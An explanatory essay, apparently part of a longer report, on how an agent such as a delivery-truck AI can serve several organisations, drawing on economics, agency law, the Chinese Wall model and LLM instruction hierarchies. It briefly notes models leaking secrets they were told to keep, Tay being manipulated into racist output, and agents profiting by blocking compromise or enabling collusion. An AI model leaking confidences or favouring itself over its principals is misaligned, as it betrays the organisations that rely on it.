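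When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Under the second principal's beliefs, the chance of eight successes in a row was 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, so that principal's weight had fallen sharply relative to the first's. On a slippery lake, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately dropped to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

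Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing principal would expect at each step if it still trusted its own beliefs. On the reliable lake, this estimate fell sharply when the agent turned away from goal 2. They suggest that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The simulation shows when this temptation would arise but not how often real principals would leave, because the simulated ones had no way to do so.

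A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the work, doubted that people would accept such an agent at all. People often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them, and they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

Critch agreed with much of this criticism in his interview with Filan. He does not think the theorem shows how agents ought to behave, and he worries that someone will use the formula on people who sign up because of false beliefs. He defends it as a way to make cooperation more attractive. If Alice and Bob could each get 25 by not sharing a robot, they would reject an equal split, which gives them 20, but accept the bet, from which each expects 27.

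In this case, though, they would be making a mistake, because the bet gives them a total of 30, whereas staying apart would give them 50. Critch's argument is stronger when failing to agree does more harm than the parties expect. He is mainly concerned that countries might race to build their own powerful AI systems because they could not agree on how to share one.

By 2020, Critch knew of only scattered interest in the result. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* later took up the idea that principals can compensate one another with weight. Critch had suggested such a trade in 2017, in which Alice gives up some of her weight in return for information that Bob has. Her beliefs would then be more accurate before the two committed to a policy, and they might have fewer disagreements to bet on.

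Principals who still disagree could set a minimum weight for each side, so that a run of bad predictions never leaves one of them with nothing. With this protection, each side would expect to get less. If neither Alice's nor Bob's weight could fall below 0.4, the robot would always split the cake, and each would expect 20 instead of 27. But whoever was wrong about the colour would still get half, and would have much less reason to abandon the agreement.

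## What happens when the organisations compete to influence the agent?

So far, the truck agent has either set the weights for its two organisations itself or taken them from an agreement between them. The organisations may also try to shift those weights in their own favour. The consortium could offer a bonus for every load of water, the cooperative could respond with a bonus for every shop visited, and either could exaggerate how badly it needs the truck.

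Economists use the term common agency when several principals separately try to influence one agent. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) mention regular diners who tie their tips to good service, and professors who use favours or threats to move up the queue for a shared secretary. In these models, a principal is anyone who offers the agent a reward, and the agent wants the rewards for itself, so it is a member rather than a delegate.

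### Bidding for the truck

Suppose the agent can carry only water on Friday (plan A), only food (plan B), or some of each (plan C). Plans A, B and C are worth €1,000, €0 and €700 to the consortium, and €0, €600 and €500 to the cooperative. None of them costs the agent anything. Each organisation knows all these values and announces what it will pay for each plan, without consulting the other. The agent chooses the plan with the highest combined offer, and each organisation pays what it offered for that plan.

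Bernheim and Whinston focus on offers they call truthful. The organisation chooses a net benefit *n* to keep. For a plan it values at *g*, it offers *g* − *n*, or nothing if that would be negative. When its offers for two plans are both above zero, the difference between the offers equals the difference between the values it places on the plans.

What an organisation can keep depends on the other one. Without the consortium's money, the agent would choose B, which is worth 6 to the cooperative. C is worth only 5 to the cooperative, so its truthful offer for C is 1 lower than its offer for B, and the consortium has to pay that 1 to get C. It keeps 7 − 1 = 6. The cooperative, in turn, has to make up the 3 that the consortium loses by getting C instead of A, so it keeps 5 − 3 = 2. The offers are then:

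| Plan | Total value | Consortium offers | Cooperative offers | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only water | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B: only food | 6 | 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| C: some of each | 12 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 |

The agent receives 4 from every plan, so it is indifferent, and by assumption it then chooses the plan with the highest total value. (If it chose A instead, the cooperative could change its choice by adding a cent to the offer for C.) Neither organisation can gain by changing its offers. The consortium could get A only by paying 4, which would again leave the consortium with 6, and the cooperative could get B only by paying 4, which would leave the cooperative with 2.

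Bernheim and Whinston prove that when all offers are truthful and no principal can gain by changing its own, the agent chooses the action with the highest total value after subtracting any cost to the agent. A principal never loses by limiting itself to truthful offers, whatever the others offer.

The agent earns 4 because the organisations disagree. Their favourite plans are worth 10 and 6 to them, a total of 16. Plan C is worth 12 to the two combined, and the agent keeps the difference. If the consortium valued A at 11, the agent would still choose C and the consortium would still keep 6, but the cooperative would have to pay 4 instead of 3. If both organisations liked C best, the agent would earn nothing. A member therefore has a financial reason not to help its organisations settle their differences.

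### When the best plan loses

The agent may not choose C if the organisations bid only for their favourite plans. Suppose the consortium offers 6 for A, the cooperative offers 6 for B, and neither offers anything for C. The agent chooses A, and the total value is 10 instead of 12. Neither organisation can improve its position alone. To get C, the consortium would have to pay the whole 6, which would leave it with 1 instead of 4. The cooperative would also have to pay 6, but C is worth only 5 to it. The agent earns 6 instead of 4, so it is unlikely to suggest the compromise.

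If the organisations can talk to each other, they can easily avoid this outcome. The consortium could offer 2 for C and the cooperative 4.5, which would leave both better off than before. Bernheim and Whinston prove that only the outcomes of truthful offers are stable once principals can communicate, even if they cannot make binding agreements. But the consortium and the cooperative may have no contact except through the truck agent. The agent's designer could require each of them to quote a price for every plan, including compromises, though an organisation could still quote too little to change the agent's choice.

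The plan can also depend on how cheaply each organisation can reward the agent. Suppose the consortium pays in fuel bought at half price, so each euro it spends is worth two to the agent. The consortium's values then count double, which raises A to 20 and C to 14 + 5 = 19, and the agent carries only water. This is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, but the consortium's larger weight comes from a fuel discount, not from how much the town needs water.

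Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, extend the efficiency result to cases where the giver may lose more or less from a reward than the agent gains. Ko, in *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints*, points out that when budgets are tight, there may be no stable set of offers under Dixit, Grossman and Helpman's definition, and proposes definitions that guarantee one. A charity that values water at 10 but has only 2 to spend will still have little influence in an auction.

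### Effort the organisations cannot see

The organisations often see only results. If the milk arrives warm, the cooperative may not know whether the agent was careless or its refrigeration unit failed. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies principals who separately offer payments that depend on such results. The combined payments bring about the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but that action is usually not the one the principals would have chosen together. The main exceptions are cases where principals acting together would lose nothing by being unable to see the agent's effort, for example because the agent cares only about its average income and not about risk.

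Under certain conditions, the agent makes too little effort because each of *J* principals weighs only 1/*J* of the gain from extra effort against the full cost of encouraging it. Suppose gentler driving would be worth 100 euros to the two organisations together and require 60 euros in extra bonuses. They would pay the bonuses if they acted together, but when they act separately, each compares its own gain of 50 euros with the 60-euro cost and decides against it.

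*Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (Dixit, 1997) applies this kind of reasoning to public bodies, which often answer to several principals with different aims. The principals' incentives can offset one another, so their combined effect is weaker than that of the incentives a single principal would give.

A simple model shows how. Each principal sets a bonus per unit of results, which may be negative, and the agent dislikes risk. With standard assumptions about risk and the cost of effort, principal *i* does best when

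*V*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ = *kb*,

where *V*ᵢ is what a unit is worth to it, *b*ᵢ is its own bonus, and *b* is the sum of all the bonuses. The number *k* is higher if results depend more on luck, if the agent dislikes risk more, or if extra effort costs it more. Adding up these equations for *n* principals gives

*b* = *V* / (1 + *nk*),

where *V* is the value of a unit to all of them together.

Suppose each unit of results on the water run is worth 90 euros to the consortium and nothing to the cooperative, and *k* = 1. If the two organisations acted as one, they would pay a bonus of 45 euros. Acting separately, the consortium offers 60 euros and the cooperative deducts 30, so the agent's net bonus is only 30 euros.

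The cooperative's deduction works like insurance. The cooperative pays the agent a fixed fee and takes 30 euros of each bonus in return, which makes the agent's income steadier. The agent then puts less effort into the water run, and the cooperative ignores how this harms the consortium.

A software agent need not have this problem. If it maximises only its average income, *k* is zero and the bonuses add up to the full 90 euros, however many principals there are. But a designer can accidentally bring the problem back. The flattening utility curves in Wagner and Lesser's method make an agent risk-averse, so it prefers a steady income to an uncertain one with the same average.

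Bernheim and Whinston suggest two remedies. The principals can pay an intermediary according to results, who alone pays the agent, or an outsider can make payments to the principals that align their interests. Either way, someone has to stop the principals from also dealing with the agent directly. If the consortium and the cooperative set up a joint booking office but kept offering the truck agent private bonuses, the office would not solve the problem. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes another scheme, based on contingent monitoring, which leads principals to coordinate their incentives if the agent's dislike of risk falls fast enough as it gets richer.

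### Rival firms with one sales agent

An outcome that is efficient for the principals may be bad for everyone else. Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, consider competing firms that independently hire the same marketing agent. In the equilibrium they describe, each firm pays the agent a commission on sales and charges the price a cartel would have chosen, without needing to make an agreement with the other firms.

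The commission largely explains why a shared agent does not help one firm take customers from another. Suppose two firms each sell bottled water for 3 euros, and a bottle costs 1 euro to produce. Each pays the agent a commission of 2 euros per bottle, which is its entire profit on the sale. If an advertisement persuades a customer to switch brands, the agent gains one commission and loses another, so it does not run the advertisement, although either firm might have done so with its own sales staff. The firms get their profits back through fixed fees that the agent pays them for the right to sell. Customers pay more for their water, and competition law may apply.

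### Menus, ties and cycles

The agent may also know things that its principals do not, such as how worn its tyres are. Each principal can then offer a menu of deals and let the agent pick. But the consortium's best menu depends on the menu the cooperative offers, and vice versa.

*Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) splits this problem into several, each with one principal. For every deal the consortium might offer, the method finds the highest payoff the agent could get by combining it with an option from the cooperative's menu. The consortium can then treat these payoffs as the agent's preferences over its deals and design its menu as if it were the only principal. The cooperative does the same, and the remaining task is to find two menus that are best responses to each other.

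Even then, the two menus may not form an equilibrium. If the agent is indifferent between two combinations of deals, the consortium's menu may be its best only if the agent picks one, and the cooperative's only if the agent picks the other. Feng gives a condition that rules this out, which always holds if the agent is never indifferent between combinations. The method works best when each principal cares only about its own dealings with the agent. It misses equilibria that depend on deals the agent doesn't choose, which a principal may keep on its menu only to deter its rival.

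Sometimes no set of offers is stable. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) revisits an example that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1982. It has two principals, each with its own agent, so it is closer to a consortium and a cooperative with separate booking agents than to a shared truck. Each agent privately knows whether action A or B suits its situation and reports this to its principal. The principal then chooses A, B or a safe action, C, and gets 6 for the right action, 5 for C and 0 for the wrong action.

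The first agent gains by lying if the second principal sometimes chooses A or B. The second agent gains by lying if the first principal sometimes chooses C. This sends the principals round in a circle:

- If the second principal always plays safe, the first can trust its agent and act on the reports.
- The second principal can then trust its own agent and act on reports as well.
- This gives the first agent a reason to lie, so the first principal retreats to C.
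- The second agent now has a reason to lie, so the second principal also retreats to C, and the circle starts again.

Roberson proves that an equilibrium exists under broad conditions if agents stay honest when lying would gain them only a little on average. This tolerance can be arbitrarily small. In Myerson's example, a tolerance of 0.1 allows an equilibrium in which the first principal acts on the report 50 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. Otherwise, both choose the safe option. An employer cannot easily find out how much temptation a person will resist, but a designer may be able to build some tolerance into a software agent.

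### Organisations that exaggerate

An organisation that offers no reward can still influence the agent by misstating what it wants. In an assistance game, an agent helps a person whose preferences it must learn, often by watching what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to an agent that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. Each person wants the agent to do what suits that person best, so each may have a reason to mislead it.

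Suppose the truck agent asks each organisation to show how it would divide the ten hours, then follows the average. The cooperative wants six hours for food and the consortium wants two. If both are honest, food gets four hours. But the cooperative can get the six it wants by asking for all ten, because the average of ten and two is six. The consortium's best reply is to ask for no food deliveries. Food then gets five hours, and the agent has learned only that one organisation wants more than five and the other wants less.

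In a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a person can quickly compute the best misleading demonstration against a widely used family of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent this kind of manipulation. They also cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

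Better averaging will not remove the incentive to behave strategically. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a procedure involves no chance and gives every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either one participant dictates the result or only two results are possible. In 1978 he extended this to procedures that use chance. If such a procedure gives every participant a best strategy, it must be a lottery over procedures in which either one participant controls the choice or only two results can occur. An agent choosing among three or more plans therefore cannot make strategic behaviour pointless for every organisation unless it gives one of them all the power or uses such a lottery.

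### Learning from what organisations do for themselves

Gibbard's theorem assumes that participants may have any preferences and care only about the final result. Fickinger and colleagues get round it by using demonstrations that matter in their own right. Suppose an organisation first carries out a plan with its own vehicles, and the agent then chooses a plan after watching. Every plan is worth a whole number of points to the organisation, from 0 to *M*, and its own work counts *β* times as much as the agent's. It therefore maximises

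*β* × (value of its own plan) + (value of the agent's plan).

An organisation that carries out anything other than one of its favourite plans loses at least *β*, because the values are whole numbers. It can gain at most *M* by misleading the agent, so if *β* is greater than *M*, it does best to act on its real preferences, whatever the other organisations do. Fickinger and colleagues call this arrangement collegial. If the values need not be whole numbers, *β* has to exceed *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap in value between any organisation's favourite plan and its next best.

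This condition can be hard to meet. In a small simulation, one person's own actions had to count more than 100 times as much as the agent's before that person behaved honestly. But a lower weight also helps. In a simple vote with three voters and three options, a third of a voter's possible preferences give them a reason to vote strategically in some situation. If each voter also receives the option they voted for, and this counts as much as the result of the vote, the share falls to a ninth.

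The truck agent could apply this by looking at how each organisation uses its own vehicles. If the consortium leaves its own lorries parked during a flood, the agent has reason to doubt that the water is urgent. This evidence is weakest when the organisations depend most on the agent, because they then do little of the work with their own vehicles and lose little by using them misleadingly.

Honest demonstrations also show only what each organisation likes best. In the auction example, the consortium would demonstrate A and the cooperative B, and the agent would never learn that C has the highest total value. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that people choose actions repeatedly, with the agent carrying out each choice only the first time a person makes it. Over time, people reveal their whole ranking. With *m* possible actions, the best total value is at most *c*√(*m* log *m*)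 times the agent's expected total value, where *c* is a constant. This guarantee is weak if *m* is large.

### Without payments

A delegate should not take bonuses from its principals, and a software agent may have no use for money. If the agent takes no bonuses, the efficiency that came from truthful offers is lost. The agent in the auction example has no offers to compare, so it has no reason of its own to prefer C and has to rely on weights or a rule that its principals have agreed on. Weakened incentives also stop being a problem, as long as the agent works equally hard without a bonus.

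The risk of collusion remains, and may even be greater. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, commissions give the agent a reason to care about the firms' combined profit. A delegate instructed to maximise the sum of its principals' utilities has that reason from the start. If its principals are rival sellers, it would avoid competition between them even without commissions.

Principals can also make payments that the agent does not keep. In the Groves–Clarke mechanism, each principal reports its values and pays for the loss its presence causes the others, which makes honest reporting its best strategy whatever the others report. In the auction example, the consortium would pay 1 and the cooperative 3, the same as with truthful offers. A delegate could run this mechanism and give the money to an outsider. Refunding the principals could give them a new reason to lie if the amounts depended on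 their reports.

If nobody can pay anyone, Gibbard's theorem applies in full. The collegial approach still works, because Fickinger and colleagues assumed no payments. Principals can also influence the agent by limiting its choices. In one of Feng's applications, one principal offers a few broad options and the other gives the agent complete freedom within each. For example, the consortium might let the truck agent choose between a flood timetable and an ordinary one, while the cooperative accepts any delivery times that fit the chosen timetable.

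Han and Xiong (2023), in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*, show that a principal may do better to keep the final decision for itself. The following case has the same structure as their example. The cooperative can lend its cold room to the consortium, which can then either share it or take it over. If they share it, each gains 1. If the consortium takes it over, the consortium gains 8 and the cooperative loses 8. If the cooperative does not lend the room, neither gains or loses anything. The agent that carries messages between them wants whatever the consortium wants.

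Suppose each organisation offers a contract that lets the agent make the final choice from a list. If the cooperative's list includes lending the room, the consortium can commit to taking the room over, and the agent will choose the loan, so the two cannot end up sharing the room. They can share it if the cooperative keeps the final decision and the consortium makes its contract public, because the cooperative can then refuse to lend the room unless the consortium has promised to share it. If both the contracts and the agent's messages are private, keeping the final decision makes no new outcome possible.

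## May an agent serve rivals, and what must it disclose or keep secret?

Suppose a second group of shops that competes with the cooperative for customers asks the truck agent to plan its deliveries too. The truck may have enough free hours for both, but the cooperative could still object, because an agent that sees both groups' orders could favour one group or pass one group's secrets to the other. The law already has rules about this for people who act on behalf of others.

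The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US rules. It is a summary by legal experts, not a statute, but courts often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. This definition fits a delegate, but a member that joins an organisation for its own purposes has duties mostly limited to what it has promised, unless it also takes on a position of trust, such as a seat on the board.

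### The duty of loyalty

A legal agent is a fiduciary, which means that it must act for its principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Under the Restatement, it may not do any of the following without consent:

- accept a significant benefit from a third party for what it does in its position,
- deal with its principal as an opposing party, or on behalf of one,
- compete with its principal or help the principal's competitors, or
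- use or pass on the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's.

A human dispatcher who runs the cooperative's truck may not buy fuel for the cooperative while also representing the seller, or tell the consortium which shop is about to close. If he also works for the consortium, he may not take a private bonus from the cooperative for cutting the consortium's trip short.

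He also may not plan the rival group's deliveries, even if he uses only public information, because the rule against helping competitors does not depend on the use of secrets. That rule ends when the relationship ends, and he may prepare to compete before he leaves. The rule on confidential information still applies after he leaves.

These duties can apply whatever the principal and agent have agreed, according to an overview of agency law by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025). UK law lets the two agree to depart from the duties, but they remain a strong default.

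### What counts as consent

A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under the Restatement, the consent is valid only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly, and discloses every material fact that it knows or should know would affect the principal's judgement. The agent need not disclose facts that the principal already knows or has said it does not want to know. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the work. "The dispatcher may work for anyone" is too vague, but "the dispatcher may plan the rival group's deliveries on Tuesdays" could be valid.

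Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reprints a Delaware judgment that rejected a director's claim of consent. Dweck was a director and officer of Kids, a clothing company. She and its president, Taxin, set up two companies of their own, which took new business from Kids' largest customers and used Kids' staff. Dweck said that her business partner, Nasser, had given her permission. The judge found that she had been deliberately vague. Nasser had supported a business that would sell to upscale department stores. That business would not have competed with Kids, which sold almost entirely to discount retailers.

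Dweck also relied on a clause in the agreement for another company she and Nasser had founded. The clause let members compete freely with that company, but the judge ruled that it covered only that company's opportunities. Permission from one organisation therefore does not release an agent from its duty to another, even if the same people are behind both.

Dweck, Taxin and their companies had to pay Kids $9,022,825 for profits it lost up to the end of 2004, and more for later years. But the judge refused to award the value of the whole business, which Nasser's expert had put at $70.8 million or more. Dweck and Taxin could lawfully have resigned and competed with Kids, and would probably have won many of its customers. They were at fault for competing while they still worked there, and for taking orders, files and employees with them.

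### Acting for both sides of a deal

An agent still has duties after its principals consent, especially if they are dealing with each other. Suppose the consortium wants to rent the cooperative's cold room, and both ask the dispatcher to negotiate for them. Under the Restatement, he must act in good faith and deal fairly with each. He must also tell each that he acts for the other, and disclose all other facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgement.

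Now suppose he knows that the consortium would pay up to 900 euros a week and the cooperative would accept 500. Each would want to know the other's figure, but both figures are confidential. Read literally, one rule requires him to disclose them and another requires him to keep them secret. He cannot avoid the problem by proposing 700 euros, because that would use each side's secret to help the other.

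Under the exception for facts that a principal does not want to know, both sides can agree, before he learns either figure, that he will not pass on their limits. If they refuse, he should act for only one of them, or carry messages without giving advice. He can also withdraw, because the Restatement allows an agent to give up its authority at any time by telling the principal, whatever their agreement says. The agent may then have to pay for breaking a contract.

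Friday's clash is different, because the consortium and the cooperative both want the truck but are not making a deal with each other. The dispatcher owes both loyalty and must follow their lawful instructions, but these duties give him no way to choose between contradictory orders. The organisations could avoid this by appointing him jointly, which the Restatement allows, and agreeing on whose work comes first.

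### *Weinberger v. UOP*

The best-known case on serving two companies at once is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.* (1983). One company, Signal, owned 50.5 per cent of the other, UOP. Signal had chosen six of UOP's thirteen directors, and five of those six were also directors or employees of Signal. In 1978 Signal wanted to buy the remaining shares.

Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, who were on both boards, studied the purchase for Signal. They used UOP's information and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. UOP's shares closed at $14.50 on the day the companies announced their negotiations. Signal offered $21, and UOP's board accepted after four business days. Signal's directors on that board abstained, and nobody showed the study to UOP's other directors.

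According to the study, Signal would earn a return of 15.7 per cent if it paid $21 and 15.5 per cent if it paid $24. The extra $3 hardly mattered to Signal, but it was worth more than $17 million to UOP's other shareholders.

The full opinion in Open Casebook shows how little bargaining took place. UOP's president, James Crawford, had come from a Signal subsidiary and was a director of both companies. He called a price of $20 to $21 "generous" and never asked for more. When Signal bought its original stake in 1975, UOP had bargained independently. Signal offered $19, UOP asked for $25, and they settled on $21. In 1978, the bank Lehman Brothers hurriedly prepared an opinion for UOP that the price was fair, and the draft it brought to the board meeting left the price blank.

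Holders of 51.9 per cent of the minority's shares then voted for the deal without knowing about the study or how quickly the bank had worked. William Weinberger, a former shareholder, sued and lost, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the vote did not protect Signal, because the shareholders had lacked the information they needed.

The court also held that there is "no dilution" of a director's duty when he serves on two boards. Arledge and Chitiea owed UOP the same loyalty as its other directors did, even though Signal employed them. They could have stayed out of the matter entirely, or UOP could have had independent people negotiate for it. Otherwise, the shared directors had to do what was best for both companies. Abstaining from the final vote was not enough, because they had already helped Signal prepare its offer.

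Anyone who stands on both sides of a deal must also prove that it is entirely fair. The court looked at the price and at how the deal came about, including its timing and what the directors disclosed, so an offer far above the market price could still be unfair.

Signal could probably have avoided much of the trouble by giving the study to employees who had no role at UOP and no access to its private data. An agent that serves two organisations should take the same precaution. If the consortium asks the truck agent how much to offer for the cold room, the agent should not use the cooperative's accounts to work out the answer.

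The court said that Delaware had no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties. That may no longer be true for controlling shareholders such as Signal, because a later Delaware court opinion mentions "Safe Harbor" amendments when discussing them.

### When sharing a director is allowed

Delaware law allows a person to serve on two boards. In *Levien v. Sinclair Oil Corporation* (1969), a judge confirmed that one person may be a director of both a parent company and its subsidiary, and owes each the same duty of good management.

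Investors in young companies often rely on this freedom. In *The Venture Capital Board Member's Survival Guide*, Bochner and Simmerman (2016) use the term "dual fiduciaries" for investment fund partners who sit on the boards of companies their funds have invested in, because they owe duties to both the fund and the company's shareholders. The fund and the company usually both want the company to grow. But when the company needs more money, it wants a high valuation, while the fund, as a buyer of new shares, wants a low one.

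In that situation, a director's duty to the fund does not excuse a decision that harms the company. In one case that Bochner and Simmerman discuss, directors from several funds apparently thought that only the board's independent member had to look after the ordinary shareholders. The court called this a seriously flawed understanding of their duties. If at least half of a board's members have such conflicts, the directors may have to prove that a deal was entirely fair, as in *Weinberger*.

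A company can also settle some conflicts in advance. Delaware law allows it to give up its claim to certain business opportunities, so that a fund's director can take them elsewhere. Bochner and Simmerman advise drafting these waivers carefully, because courts have not fully explored how far they are enforceable. The truck agent could ask the cooperative for a similar waiver that lets it accept any delivery work the cooperative has turned down.

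US law is stricter when the companies compete with each other. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, unless their competing sales are small. The ban applies even if the person has treated both companies fairly and both have consented, because it protects competition, and through it the companies' customers.

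### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms that advise competing clients often keep the clients' advisers apart. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) presents a model of this practice that a computer system can enforce. At the time, the London Stock Exchange's requirements for this separation had the force of law in the UK.

The model groups files by company, then puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. If a firm has files on Bank A, Bank B and an oil company, the two banks are in one class and the oil company is in another.

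A new analyst may open any file she likes. If she opens one of Bank A's, the system closes Bank B's files to her, but she can still read the oil company's. Sandhu (1992) gives the similar example of a consultant fresh out of graduate school, who loses access to every other bank after reading about one. In general, a user may open a file only if

- it belongs to a company whose files the user has already opened, or
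- it belongs to a class in which the user has not opened any files.

To apply this rule, the system must record which files each user has opened. Brewer and Nash keep this record in a table *N*, in which *N*(*u*, *r*) becomes true once user *u* has opened file *r*. They contrast their model with Bell-LaPadula, then the standard in military security, which determines access by comparing labels on people and files and keeps no such record.

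Bank A's secrets can still reach Bank B under the first rule. Suppose one analyst has read the files of Bank A and an oil company, and another has read those of Bank B and the same oil company. If the first analyst copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's files, the second analyst can read them there. A second rule therefore lets a user write in a company's files only if the first rule gives the user access to them and the user has not read confidential files about any other company.

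This restriction is severe, because an analyst who has read about both Bank A and the oil company cannot write in either one's files. Likewise, the truck agent may read the files of both the consortium and the cooperative, since they do not compete, but once it had, it could not write in either set. The second rule would stop it from adding the closing shop to the consortium's list of possible shelters, but also from entering its own arrival time in the consortium's timetable.

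Brewer and Nash make an exception for sanitised information, which the firm has disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Anyone may read it and pass it on. The truck agent could, for example, mark Friday morning as "unavailable" without naming a customer. But disguise works only if there are enough possible sources. If the firm has just two banks as clients, Bank B's analyst will know that "a major bank" means the other one.

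Designers can also relax the second rule by applying it to each working session instead of each person. The analyst could then open a session with access only to Bank A's files and write to them. This prevents a program from copying the oil company's data into Bank A's files, but she may still remember what she read about the oil company that morning.

### What the wall costs

A firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class of competitors. It needs two to advise the two banks, and five if it also advises five car makers. Brewer and Nash point out that even five may be too few. If each analyst has read about a different car maker but all five have read about the same oil company, none of them can advise that company's rival.

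The firm also can no longer reassign staff freely. If Bank B's analyst falls ill, a colleague who has read Bank A's files cannot take over, however urgent the work is. To keep a replacement available, a manager has to stop someone from reading any bank's files, which makes that person less useful in the meantime.

The wall also protects only secrets. A firm with a separate analyst for each bank still needs both banks' consent under the Restatement, because it is helping two competitors. Before consenting, the banks should know that the wall may keep the firm from telling them something they need to know. If Bank A plans to bid for a building and Bank B's analyst has learned that Bank B will bid too, the firm can't warn Bank A.

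### Copies of one software agent

If a haulage company uses the truck agent to serve both the cooperative and its rival, the company, not the truck agent, must be loyal, disclose the conflict and obtain consent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and only a person has the capacity to act as an agent. Software is not a person under present law, so an artificial agent is not a legal agent, however much it decides by itself.

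This limits what the company can achieve by running two copies of the same software. Even if the copies share no memory, one company is still working for two competitors, so it needs consent just as it would if it used two human dispatchers.

Separate copies could still help to protect secrets. Brewer and Nash, writing about human users, warn against treating each combination of a user and a program as a separate user, because one person could then read both banks' files by opening them in different programs. By the same reasoning, two copies do not keep the clients' secrets separate if one employee can question both. They might if they answer to different people and share no memory, files or logs. The company would also have to avoid training the underlying model on either client's data, because every later copy could then contain it.

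Software could also be more flexible than a person. An analyst cannot forget Bank A's plans when her firm needs her to advise Bank B, and the Brewer-Nash model has no rule for reopening a closed file. A company could delete the copy that worked for Bank A and start a fresh one for Bank B. If nothing from the first copy survives, there is a good case for treating the second as a new adviser. But the company would need to show Bank A that it had deleted everything, including notes the copy had left in shared files. Telling the old copy to keep quiet would protect Bank A much less, since language models sometimes reveal what they have been told to keep secret.

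### RealPage

Rivals can also get into legal trouble by sharing software that serves all of their interests. RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022, alleging that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents.

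The renters' concern about RealPage was the one that Bernheim and Whinston raised about rival firms with a shared sales agent, that serving all the firms well may harm the firms' customers. The renters were not alleging that RealPage had betrayed any of its clients. The landlords' consent does not resolve the concern, because the harm would fall on the renters.

A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of the renters' case, according to a filing of 15 October 2026. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 for homes in properties licensed to use the software. The defendants who settled agreed to change how they do business but deny any wrongdoing. The court did not decide who was right, so the settlements do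 not establish whether sharing such software is illegal.

Public authorities have brought a separate case in North Carolina. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. RealPage and the property manager Willow Bridge later settled with the US Department of Justice. RealPage then argued that its federal settlement had left the states with nothing to sue over. A group of states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

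## How well do language-model agents serve several parties at once?

The company that runs the truck agent legally owes the duties of loyalty, but the agent's software has to carry them out. Suppose the truck agent is a language-model agent, in which a large language model makes the decisions and can use tools such as a booking system. Designers of older kinds of agent specified the roles and rankings by hand, but a language model learns most of its behaviour in training, and most of that training is designed around a single user.

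### Built for one user

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled by source. The usual labels are "system" for background instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this format has no separate label for a second user. If the consortium and the cooperative both write to the truck agent, a developer normally has to put both names and requests under the one "user" label.

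Training follows the same pattern. Developers first train the model on many requests, each paired with one good response. They then typically use people's preferences to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. If the consortium prefers one plan and the cooperative another, that score cannot show what each would lose.

Until recently, most AI products were designed for one person working with one agent, which Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* calls a "single-player" experience. Tools such as Claude Tag now put people and agents in the same workspace, but they are used for goals that a team shares, and two independent organisations may not have any goals in common.

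### How developers rank instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives every instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI sets the root and system rules. Developers are customers who build applications on its models, and guidelines are defaults that a user can override implicitly. When instructions conflict, the higher level prevails. This rule, *lex superior*, works here because everyone who uses an application is already in the same hierarchy.

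Within a level of authority, a later instruction overrides an earlier one. If both organisations wrote to the truck agent as users in one conversation, a literal reading of this rule would let the consortium's call on Thursday override the cooperative's booking. The rule, known as *lex posterior*, lets either organisation win by repeating its instruction. A careful model might still avoid that result, because the 2025 Spec also tells it to look for conflicts and consider the intent behind instructions. The Spec tells it to ask before taking costly actions if the intent is unclear, but asking does not determine which organisation should get the truck.

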